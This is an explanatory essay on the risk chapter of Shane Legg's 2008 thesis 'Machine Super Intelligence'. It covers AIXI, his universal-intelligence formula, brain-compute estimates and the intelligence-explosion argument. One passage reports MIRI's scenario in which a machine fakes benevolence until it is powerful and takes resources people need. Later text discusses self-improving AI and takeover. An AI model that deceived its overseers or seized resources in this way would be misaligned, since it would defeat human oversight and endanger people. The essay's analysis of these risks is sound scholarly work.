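# The risk chapter of Shane Legg's 2008 thesis "Machine Super Intelligence"

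## What is the thesis about, and where does the discussion of danger come in it?

*Machine Super Intelligence* is the doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who two years later co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg defended it at the University of Lugano in Switzerland on 17 June 2008. Most of it is mathematics about an ideal learning machine that nobody could build because it would need infinite computing power. In the closing chapter, Legg argues in ordinary prose that nobody can rule out superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more able than any human to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. In roughly the last two pages, he argues that people should study the dangers of such machines at once.

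Those two pages use words like "goal" and "intelligence" as the earlier chapters define them, so the argument about danger is hard to judge without some of the mathematics.

### The author and his examiners

In June 2008 Legg was a doctoral student in his mid-thirties, with degrees from the universities of Waikato and Auckland. He had spent about four years at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, near Lugano. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the research, and in his acknowledgements Legg thanks it for backing "blue-sky research" that many funders would not support.

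Legg's supervisor was Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, who had invented the ideal machine that the thesis is about. According to the University of Lugano's (USI's) notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the other committee members were Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA and the Technical University of Munich, who was co-advisor; Fernando Pedone and Matthias Hauswirth of Lugano's faculty; and Marco Wiering of Utrecht University, the external member.

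### An agent, an environment and a reward

The whole thesis is based on a model in which an agent exchanges signals with its environment, which is everything the agent has to deal with. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The observation is ordinary information, and the reward is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

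The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. Mathematically, an agent is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The model doesn't specify how either one works internally, so the agent could be a program or a person pushing buttons.

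Legg illustrates this with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show (0, 1 or 2). The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $0 or $1. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time, while each other guess wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the heads and adjusts its guesses can do better.

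The framework uses rewards instead of telling the agent what to do. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the paper on which Legg based much of Chapters 1 and 4, compares the problem to testing animals. Experimenters can't explain to an animal what its goal is, so they guide it with food. The paper acknowledges a drawback, which is that a bad result may mean either that the agent cannot do the task or that it never worked out what the task was. The agent's goal in this framework is whatever the environment rewards, and is not specified separately.

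"As much reward as it can" is still ambiguous because the timing of rewards matters. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle and sticks to it, while another explores for 90 cycles at an average of 0.1 and then earns 1 per cycle from then on. The first agent leads 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the second leads 919 to 500 after 1,000. To settle such cases, the designer has to specify how much later rewards count, usually by multiplying each reward by a discount factor that shrinks with time.

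### AIXI

An agent that knew exactly which environment it was in would only need to calculate the best action, though the calculation would be enormous. The more interesting problem is how an agent should act when it doesn't know its environment. Ray Solomonoff solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1960s, for a predictor that reads a sequence of digits and guesses the next one. His predictor keeps every computable explanation that fits the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting and called the resulting agent AIXI.

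In each cycle AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description.
2. It adjusts the weights by the history so far. Environments that made the actual observations and rewards likely gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. It runs through all possible futures, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later turn, and works out the weighted average of the discounted reward that would follow each action open to it now.
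4. It takes the action with the highest average.

No real machine can do this, so AIXI is a theoretical limit to prove theorems about. The search is endless, and step 1 also needs the length of the shortest program for each environment. No general method can find that length, because a very short candidate may run for so long that nobody can tell whether it will ever produce the right output.

Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He also proved that if some general agent can eventually learn to behave optimally in a class of environments, the version of AIXI built for that class will learn to as well.

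Both results are a bit weaker than they sound, as Legg acknowledges. He borrows an example from Hutter in which an agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward for ever and the other to none, and the agent cannot go back. AIXI can only guess, as can any other agent that hasn't been told which door is which. The theorems also put no general limit on how long learning takes. If only one of a great many buttons gives a reward, AIXI has to try them one at a time, as any other agent would.

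### A number for intelligence

In Chapter 4 Legg turns the theory round and uses it to define intelligence itself. He starts from a large collection of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boils them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then he translates the sentence into a formula, which he calls universal intelligence:

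Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ (a capital upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent that receives it.
- μ is an environment. Σ means "add up over all of them", where "all" covers every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because the totals have a ceiling, the formula needs no separate discount factor.
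- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. It is 1/2 for a complexity of 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on.

An example with only two environments shows the effect of the weights. One environment has complexity 2 and weight 1/4, and the other has complexity 5 and weight 1/32. Agent A does better than agent B in the simple environment, and B does better than A in the complex one by exactly the same margin.

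| Agent | V at complexity 2 | V at complexity 5 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.228 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1/4 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.053 |

A scores more than four times as high as B. An agent that earned all the available reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one would score only 1/32. Another agent could match that score by earning an eighth of the available reward in the simple environment.

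The measure gives simple problems so much weight that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is rated less intelligent than a trivial program that can only learn to continue the sequences 0000… and 1111…. Legg points this out himself and grants that it is counter-intuitive, but he thinks such cases arise only with artificial constructions like chess machines, since any human who can play chess can also spot a row of zeros.

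Legg weights environments by simplicity because he thinks a test of intelligence should reward good bets rather than luck. He imagines a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. An intelligent player says "Yes" and dies, while a very dim one who never noticed the pattern may survive. The weights in the formula ensure that, on average, a player does better by trusting the simpler pattern.

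A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the computer it runs on. In the toy case, a computer on which the two lengths were swapped would rank B ahead of A. Legg acknowledges that agents' ranking can change in this way. He expects the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference computer is simple, but says that nobody has yet found an elegant solution. The score also can't be computed exactly, for the same reason that AIXI can't, and he offers it as a definition, not a practical test.

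The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, in a version without discounting. This is less of a discovery than it might seem because, as Legg and Hutter explain, the measure derives from an earlier ranking of agents by Hutter in which AIXI came top. The case for calling what it measures "intelligence" has to rest on the one-sentence definition and on how faithfully the formula captures it. If one accepts that the formula does capture it, then "superintelligent" has a fairly exact meaning, namely a score far above any human's. The formula measures only how well an agent gets reward, whatever the reward is for.

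### Where the danger comes in

The thesis has seven chapters. Chapter 1 surveys definitions and tests of intelligence. Chapter 2 introduces Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI for readers who find Hutter's accounts too technical. In Chapter 3, Legg sorts environments into classes and works out in which of them a general agent can learn to behave optimally. Chapter 4 contains the formula for universal intelligence and his replies to its critics. In Chapter 5, he proves theorems on the limits of prediction by computable programs. Chapter 6, the most practical, presents a learning algorithm that sets its own learning rate, with experiments comparing it to the standard methods. Chapter 7 is titled "Discussion".

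This closing chapter runs from page 135 to page 148, the end of the main text. After a short introduction, Legg spends about two pages on whether superintelligent machines are possible and about seven on how people might build them. The risk section, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", begins near the bottom of page 146 and fills the rest of the chapter. It takes up about two of the main text's nearly 150 pages and contains no formulas.

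The subject takes up a small share of the thesis, but that does not mean Legg saw it as an afterthought. He opens the chapter by calling the thesis's title "deliberately provocative", and says that one aim of the whole work is to promote superintelligent machines as an important topic for scientific study. He also says that the theory would matter little if such machines were impossible in practice, and he uses this closing chapter to try to show that the rest of the thesis is worthwhile.

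In the preface, Legg goes through the thesis chapter by chapter and says which ideas are his and what has already been published. Much of the technical work grew out of papers with Hutter, and the learning rule in Chapter 6 came from Hutter's handwritten notes. Of Chapter 7, which contains the argument about danger, Legg says only that the discussion is his own and previously unpublished, so it had not been reviewed by a journal's referees. The abstract that USI printed with the notice of the defence describes the end of the thesis as "more speculative" than what comes before.

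The risk section gives special attention to one organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It worked on making very powerful AI safe. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote about "Friendly AI", the Institute's name for an AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity and stay that way.

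Legg calls the Institute perhaps the premier organisation devoted to the safe development of powerful AI. According to a speaker's biography on Lecture List, a website that announces public talks, he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize on completing his doctorate, then became a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit.

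## Why did Legg think superintelligent machines were possible?

Legg opens the closing chapter by writing that the idea of superintelligent machines is "almost taboo" among AI researchers, who assure the public that the cleverest computer in the world is perhaps as smart as an ant. He attributes this to the field's history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's pioneers, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Progress was much slower, and funders cut their support in a period now called the "AI winter". Interest picked up in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, but these also disappointed. By 2008 the field had recovered some of its reputation, and there were small conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities at about human level or above. But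 Legg says most researchers still doubted that they would see such machines in their lifetime.

With these readers in mind, Legg argues only that the possibility of superintelligent machines "cannot be completely discounted". He doesn't try to show that they will arrive, or when. This is enough for his purpose, because he thinks even a small probability would justify preparing early. But a reader who accepts every step of the argument still can't tell whether the probability is one in two or one in a thousand.

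### Can a machine be intelligent at all?

Legg starts by saying that people outside the field commonly believe machines can only be strictly logical, can't do anything nobody programmed them to do, and can't surpass their makers. He calls these beliefs "baseless myths" and gives counterexamples. Programs had produced designs their programmers never thought of, and could beat their makers at chess and backgammon. Computers could also play a provably perfect game of checkers.

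The examples refute the claim that a machine can't outdo its creator. But they are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each program did one narrow thing. Legg's own measure gives Deep Blue a low score for that reason.

Another objection is that humans have some special ingredient that machines lack by definition, such as a non-physical consciousness. Legg calls this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things depend on a force outside ordinary physics. He grants that nobody can rule it out until someone builds an intelligent machine without the ingredient, but he argues against it from science's track record of explaining many things that people once attributed to God or magic. Legg could have added that a machine without consciousness could still score highly for universal intelligence.

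### Is the brain the best possible intelligence?

Legg argues that if the brain is a machine, it is certainly not the most intelligent one possible. His first reason is that a computer can be much larger and use much more power than any brain that could have evolved. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer can fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and draw 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much power.

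Legg's figure of 10 megawatts looks high for 2008. The top ten machines in TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, drew an average of 1.32 megawatts that June, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2008). The highest reported figure was still only 6.95 megawatts in late 2010, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2010). A year later, TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) listed Japan's K computer at 12.66 megawatts. These measurements leave out some cooling and backup equipment, so Legg may have meant a whole facility, but he cites no source for his figure. Using 1.32 megawatts reduces the ratio to about 53,000, which is still very large.

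A bigger problem is that power consumption doesn't measure what a machine can do. Gizmodo's *How Much Power Does It Take To Simulate The Human Brain?* reports an estimate by Kwabena Boahen, a computer scientist at Stanford, that a processor as smart as a human brain would need 10 megawatts. If he is right, Legg's giant room would hold one human-level mind, and the factor of 400,000 would mostly reflect how much less efficient chips are than brains. The point still stands that engineers can keep adding hardware, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull.

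Legg then compares the brain's wiring with a computer's. An axon is the fibre that carries signals away from a neuron.

| | Axon | Wire on a chip | Legg's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Frequency | a few hundred hertz at most | 4 billion hertz | 20 million times higher |

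The divisions are correct if "a few hundred" means 200, but the figures overstate the chip's advantage. Legg uses the speed of light in empty space, which no signal in a wire reaches, and 45 nanometres was the label for the newest generation of chips, whose actual wires were mostly wider. This hardly weakens his conclusion, which is only that axons could be better by "at least a few orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). If the true signal speed were a hundred times lower, the wire would still be 40,000 times faster than the axon.

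Legg acknowledges that some people might question whether an electrochemical spike in an axon is directly comparable to an electrical pulse in a wire. He answers that an axon's main function is to carry information.

The comparison seems fair for axons, but it covers only wiring. The brain makes up for its slow parts by having a huge number of them work at once. Legg estimates a few pages later that the fastest supercomputer of 2008 had only a tenth of the brain's computing power, despite its much faster wires. Speed also isn't the same as intelligence under the thesis's mathematical definition, which doesn't limit how long an agent may think between turns. A copy of a brain that ran a million times faster would get the same score as the original unless it used the extra time to make better choices.

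Legg also doubts that intelligent machines should copy the brain's design. Even the most gifted savants are far worse than ordinary computers at storing information and calculating. A machine could use different specialised algorithms for different problems, and it could copy its knowledge directly to another machine instead of having to teach it. He adds that machines already carry more, fly higher and see further than any animal, and asks why intelligence should be different.

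The argument about copying and memory is probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on comparing axons with wires. A machine that matched a human in everything else and also had a computer's memory would already be more capable. It is harder to show that a machine could be far more capable than any human, and Legg doesn't estimate how far machines could surpass us. He also warns that a machine that is possible in principle might still be too hard for people to build.

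### Scaling down AIXI

Legg considers three ways people might build a superintelligent machine. The one closest to his own work is to find a smaller version of AIXI that is still useful. He lists several attempts, including the learning algorithm in Chapter 6 and AIXItl, Hutter's version with limits on the length and running time of the programs it considers. He says none of them comes close to achieving AIXI's power in practice.

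His theorems in Chapter 5 explain part of the difficulty. No computable program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Even a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some moderate complexity must be very complex. Beyond a certain level of complexity, good predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any particular program is one, a limit of the kind Kurt Gödel found in mathematics.

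Many of these problems disappear for sequences that a program can produce within even a loose time limit. The target should therefore be sequences that take little computation, though Legg says nobody knows how best to define that class, let alone how to learn to predict its members efficiently. He suspects that the breakthrough may come when someone finds a powerful algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequences, and that the algorithm's structure would then imply a definition of the class.

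Legg says nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come. He thinks the same is true of Bayesian networks, artificial neural networks, reasoning engines and a dozen other techniques, any of which might suddenly advance. He concludes that people can do little to estimate the odds.

### Simulating the brain

A second possibility is to copy the brain, the one design that we know works. One obstacle is that no instrument in 2008 could record which neurons fired across a sizeable area of a brain, exactly when they fired, and how they were connected. The other is the brain's complexity. Legg counts hundreds of billions of neurons and hundreds of trillions of synapses, the junctions between them, and compares the wiring to "an ocean of tangled spaghetti".

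Legg replies that engineers could simulate a brain without understanding the whole of it. If they reproduce its basic units faithfully and connect them properly, the simulation will behave like the original, even if nobody can say why. This helps with the brain's complexity but not much with the difficulty of observing it, since someone still has to find out how the units are connected.

Legg also thinks that much of the brain isn't essential to intelligence. People born without a cerebellum, one of the brain's largest parts, are still intellectually able. The neocortex, the outer layer responsible for language, planning and logical thought, matters most, and it has the same six-layer structure almost everywhere. That suggests a single learning mechanism that adapts to whatever input it receives. In one experiment, researchers rewired newborn ferrets to swap the inputs to the parts of the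 cortex that normally handle sight and sound, and each part learned to process its new input. If the same holds for humans, scientists need to understand one mechanism rather than many.

Two groups were already simulating parts of the brain. The Blue Brain project in Lausanne calibrated its model of one cortical column, a small unit of the cortex, against rat tissue and said the model was accurate. A group at IBM said it had simulated a neocortex on the scale of a mouse's, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, at a seventh of real-time speed. A human cortex has about 2,000 times as many synapses, so by simple scaling, running one in real time would take about 14,000 times as much computing power. Legg reports that the IBM group claimed its model produced brain-like waves, but such waves are far from intelligent behaviour.

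### How much computing power does a brain need?

To show that supercomputers weren't hopelessly far behind, Legg makes an estimate that he calls crude. A human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second. If each synapse performs one operation each time a neuron fires, then

10^14 synapses × 100 per second = 10^16 operations per second.

The world's fastest computer at the time, IBM's Roadrunner, could do about 10^15 floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second, or FLOPS. Legg expected machines with 10^16 FLOPS in a few years. If his estimate of the computing power needed was 100 times too low, he wrote, people would have to wait 10 years for a powerful enough computer.

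Legg gives the right speed for Roadrunner but makes two small mistakes about it. He places it at the US defence department, whereas TOP500 placed it at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. He also calls the test LAPACK; it was actually Linpack, in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations.

The pessimistic case calls for 10^18 FLOPS, a thousand times Roadrunner's speed. To get there in ten years, the top speed would have to double every year. That was a reasonable guess at the time, as the combined speed of all 500 listed machines had more than doubled in the previous year. Here is what happened:

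| List | Fastest machine | Linpack speed (FLOPS) | Multiple of 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 | 0.1 |
| November 2011 | K computer | 1.05 × 10^16 | 1 |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10^17 | 12 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.10 × 10^18 | 110 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 × 10^18 | 220 |

Legg was right about the next few years. Speeds doubled about once a year until the K computer, and then growth slowed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) noted that growth across the whole list had fallen well below the trend seen until 2013. Ten years after the thesis, Summit had about an eighth of the speed that the pessimistic case required. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) named Frontier as the first machine past 10^18 operations per second, 14 years after the thesis. If Legg meant ten years from the first machine with 10^16, he was only about six months out. According to TOP500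 (2026), the fastest machine since June 2026 is LineShine in China, which is only twice as fast as Frontier was.

Linpack also requires high precision, which a brain simulation may not need. Frontier was already about six times faster on a test with lower precision.

The estimate for the brain is much less certain than any of these speeds. Firing 100 times a second is closer to a neuron's maximum rate than to its average. If the average were once a second, the same calculation would give 10^14, less than Roadrunner's speed. If a program needed 100 steps to imitate one synapse's response to one spike, the answer would be 10^18. Legg says that molecular neuroscientists tend to think the true figure is much higher, while some theoretical neuroscientists think it could be lower.

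A later review from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOPS, which is 100,000 times Legg's figure. Open Philanthropy explains that none of the review's methods directly gives the minimum computing power needed, because the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's way. The review also treats creating or training the system as a substantial further challenge. Legg similarly concedes that nobody knows how much computing power intelligence takes until a simulation produces it.

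This kind of argument was about ten years old. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. In his closing chapter, Legg uses similar numbers to support the weaker claim that nobody can rule it out.

### Artificial evolution

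The third approach is to have a computer evolve intelligent agents by repeatedly varying them and keeping those that do best. Natural evolution shows that this can work, at least on a whole planet over billions of years, but no foreseeable computer could repeat that. Legg therefore looks for shortcuts. Simple cells appeared roughly 4 billion years ago, and multicellular life took about another 3 billion years to evolve. Programmers can skip those 3 billion years by giving each agent a ready-made virtual body. They could also select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favors it only when it helps spread genes.

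Evolving intelligent agents requires a fitness function, a score that decides which agents survive. Legg suggests using universal intelligence as that score. Agents would begin with trivial pattern problems, and harder ones would be added gradually, as long as the agents could still solve the easy ones. But someone would first have to turn the formula for universal intelligence into a practical test, and he says nobody knows how well it would guide evolution. A misleading score can make even a problem that looks simple practically unsolvable.

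Another difficulty is that nobody knows whether the agents should be neural networks, ordinary programs or something else. A population also tends to collapse into close relatives of its best member, after which evolution gets stuck. It's hard to prevent this by keeping agents that look different, since two neural networks can look completely different and still compute the same function. Legg and Hutter had worked on a method that preserves a spread of fitness scores instead of comparing the agents' designs. Another option is to start from a rough model of the neocortex and let evolution tune it.

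Even with all of these savings, Legg thinks computing power is probably the biggest obstacle. He suggests that a worldwide network of volunteers' computers might be the closest anyone could come to nature's scale. Volunteers had already given more than 2 million years of computer time to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

### The route AI has taken

The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks, one of the techniques that Legg lists in passing as candidates for a sudden advance. They are not scaled-down versions of AIXI, simulated brains or products of artificial evolution. Developers first train most of them to predict the next piece of a text, by adjusting billions of connection strengths a little at a time, and then train them further with rewards. This method is fairly close to the algorithm Legg hoped for under the theoretical approach, one that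 efficiently predicts many kinds of sequences, but it came mostly from experiment rather than from the theory of AIXI.

His remark that a few billion dollars would buy much larger machines has also held up, though the largest no longer top the supercomputer ranking. In November 2026, ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reported that the two largest AI data centres tracked by the research company Epoch AI had the equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Open Philanthropy, the V100, an older and slower Nvidia chip, performs up to 10^14 FLOPS. Even at that speed, 2.1 million chips would have a peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOPS, or 20,000 times Legg's estimate for a brain.

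## Why did he think the danger had to be studied at once?

Legg begins the risk section by conceding that nobody can know whether scaled-down AIXI, brain simulation or artificial evolution will ever produce a truly intelligent machine. For his purpose it is enough that they might not all fail, because the impact would be huge if one succeeded. He writes in continuous prose, but his argument goes roughly like this:

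1. Humans dominate life on earth because of their intelligence, not their size, strength or speed. A machine that greatly surpassed human intelligence would be a source of enormous power.
2. Soon after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, someone will build a much larger and more powerful one, and this will lead to an intelligence explosion.
3. The result could be unprecedented wealth and opportunity, or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".
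4. There is at least a small probability that this will happen in the foreseeable future.
5. People work out the social and ethical side of a technology slowly, often only after it has caused problems. If they wait until intelligent machines seem very likely to appear soon, they won't have time to think the issues through.
6. So people should start working on these issues now.

One objection to the opening claim is that human dominance required hands, language, large populations and thousands of years of accumulated tools as well as intelligence. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) wrote a few years after the thesis, makes the same comparison between humans and other animals and answers a similar objection. It replies that guns and money may beat a clever person, but intelligence produced both. That is a fair reply, but humans took a very long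 time to produce them, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a clever machine would become powerful.

### Preparing without knowing the odds

Legg's reasoning resembles the case for insuring a house, which doesn't require the owner to believe that a fire is likely or know how one would start. He never says that a disaster is likely or gives a probability for one, even assuming that intelligent machines appear. The "small probability" he mentions is the chance that they appear at all.

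He also doesn't explain how a machine would come to do harm. He notes that nightmare scenarios are common in science fiction, but thinks this is probably because villainous machines are convenient for the plot, so he isn't treating the stories as evidence. MIRI is more specific, saying that a machine might have goals that looked safe to its designers but that it could best achieve by taking resources people need to live. The machine might also fake benevolence until it was powerful, which would make it very hard to test.

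Because Legg leaves such scenarios out, a reader who finds all of them far-fetched can still accept his argument. But leaving them out also makes his advice vague. Readers learn that safety and ethics need attention, but not which problem to work on first.

### The end of Good's sentence

Legg takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which he quotes. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Legg's quotation ends with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

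Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Legg puts a full stop before these words and doesn't mark the cut.

Good's condition matters in a discussion of risk because it means people can stop inventing things only if they can control the machine. That is more specific than anything Legg says about the danger in his own words. The condition is also strange, because people would be relying on the machine to teach them how to control it, and they could trust what it taught them only if it was already docile.

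There is no good reason to suspect that Legg was hiding anything, since writers who use the passage almost always leave the condition out, according to Gizmodo. MIRI stops the quotation at the same place. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also summarise Good's idea without the condition in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, although they are writing for an organisation that aims to prevent a catastrophe. Writers also tend to omit the first sentence of Good's article, in which he claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Legg instead wanted people to begin studying such machines early.

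Good had written about the machines' goals before 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces both the intelligence explosion and the need for human-friendly goals to a lecture Good gave in 1959. Good said in the lecture that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to human extinction, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

### An example with invented numbers

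A small calculation with invented numbers shows what Legg's conclusion depends on. Legg himself doesn't calculate anything in the risk section.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a superintelligent machine arrives in the foreseeable future. If nobody has prepared, there is a 20% chance that its arrival ends in a disaster, which would cost the equivalent of $1,000 trillion. A research programme that starts now would cost $1 billion and reduce the 20% to 19%. The expected loss is

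chance of arrival × chance of disaster after arrival × cost of a disaster.

The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × $1,000 trillion = $10 trillion without the research and $9.5 trillion with it. The programme saves $500 billion on average, or 500 times what it costs, even though it removes only a twentieth of the danger. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected loss without research | Expected loss with research | Net benefit after paying for it |
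|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $499 billion |
| Chance of arrival is 0.01% | $20 billion | $19 billion | 0 |
| A disaster costs $1 trillion | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| The research doesn't work | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | −$1 billion |
| The research also raises the chance of arrival to 5.5% | $10 trillion | $10.45 trillion | −$451 billion |

The table compares doing the research now with never doing it, but people could also wait until the machine looks close. If they always got enough warning and the late research worked just as well, waiting would be the better plan, because they would pay the $1 billion only in the 5% of cases where the machine arrives, an average of $50 million.

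The result changes if late research is too rushed to do much good. If late research reduces the chance of disaster only from 20% to 19.9%, it saves $50 billion on average, and starting now is better by about $449 billion. So without the claim that ethical thought is slow, Legg has a case for studying the danger at some point, but not for doing so in 2008.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

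In the example, someone could justify the programme at almost any probability, however low, by assuming a bigger disaster. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, as in Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The same reasoning would support spending money on many absurd dangers. Legg is somewhat open to this objection because he asks only for "at least a small probability" and doesn't say how small.

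I think the objection would be serious if Legg had nothing but the size of the stakes to go on.

He has more than that, because earlier in the closing chapter he describes several ways of building such a machine that experts were working on. Expert opinion at the time was also consistent with a probability well above zero. MIRI reports that 41% of participants at a 2006 conference on the field's fiftieth anniversary said machines would never reach the human level, so most did not say this. The physicist Michael Nielsen put the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2100 between 0.2% and about 70%. In the example, the research saves $20 billion on average if the chance of arrival is 0.2% and $7 trillion if it is 70%, both far more than it costs.

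Legg's case is also easier to make because his request is modest. He wants people to think about the problem, and he doesn't propose stopping AI research. A ban would require far greater sacrifices, and justifying one would require a much better idea of the odds. But even modest research needs money and people, and Legg doesn't compare this danger with others that compete for them, such as nuclear war or pandemics.

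### Would early work help?

In 2008 nobody knew what kind of machine to prepare for. A safety method for simulated brains or evolved agents might have been useless for the neural networks that companies later built.

Some early work can stay useful even if the design of the machines changes. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use Legg and Hutter's measure to explain what superintelligence means and treat AIXI as its theoretical limit, but they admit that a significant gap remains between this theory and AI practice. Work on moral and political questions probably lasts better, because people can discuss who should control a very powerful machine, and what it should be for, without knowing how it works.

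To show that moral progress is slow, Legg cites gender and racial equality, which people debated for centuries and many parts of the world still don't accept. The example supports his claim, but if the ethics of intelligent machines also takes centuries, starting a few decades early won't settle it. The example also concerns injustices that already existed, so it doesn't show that people can make much moral progress on a technology before it arrives. Legg can reply that partial progress is still worthwhile, since in the invented example a reduction of one percentage point was more than enough.

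More worryingly, early safety work could bring the machine closer. Someone who learns the theory of AIXI to study safety could also use it to help build the machine. Legg doesn't discuss this problem, although his suggestion of using universal intelligence to evolve better agents is a good example of it.

In the invented example, if the research reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to 19%, raising the chance of arrival from 5% to about 5.3% cancels the benefit. If the research halves the chance of disaster, the chance of arrival would have to double to cancel it. So work specifically on safety is easier to defend than work that advances AI in general and might also make it safer. How much difference a few researchers make also matters. Companies and universities had plenty of other reasons to pursue AI, whereas Legg described the people thinking about its dangers as a "small but growing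 number".

### From a first machine to an explosion

Legg writes that after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence, a much larger machine will follow "for sure". He doesn't give a reason, but a plausible one is that a successful demonstration would attract money and competitors. Events since then have supported his prediction. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that developers use for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Developers scaled up without waiting for people to agree that anyone had demonstrated general intelligence.

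The next step, from the larger machine to an intelligence explosion, is much weaker. Legg says the first leads to the second and then quotes Good. But Good starts with a machine already far better than any human at every intellectual activity, including machine design. The first machine with general intelligence might be no better at designing computers than an ordinary person, and ordinary people can't design them. Legg presumably expects the larger machine to close this gap, but he doesn't say how much larger it would have to be.

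Even if someone builds Good's ultraintelligent machine, his premises don't imply an intelligence explosion. If the first such machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 150, the next scores 175, and each later gain is half the previous one, no machine will ever reach 200. If each machine is instead 50% better than the last, the scores go 100, 150, 225, 338 and so on without limit. In both cases every machine designs a better machine. Good needs a reason to expect the second pattern. He also needs each generation to arrive quickly, because growth without limit wouldn't look much like an explosion if each new machine took twenty years.

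Legg's argument does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. A machine that slowly became far more capable than humans could also be dangerous, and the ethical questions would still be difficult. But people would have more time to learn from the early machines, so it would be less important to start studying the danger before those machines existed.

### Is AI research feeding on itself?

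By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work of AI research, so researchers could begin to look for the feedback Good had described. That feedback requires more than AI systems helping with research. Under the stricter test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), each system must help produce a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates research assistance from a sustained process that needs little human direction, and describes the latter as uncertain.

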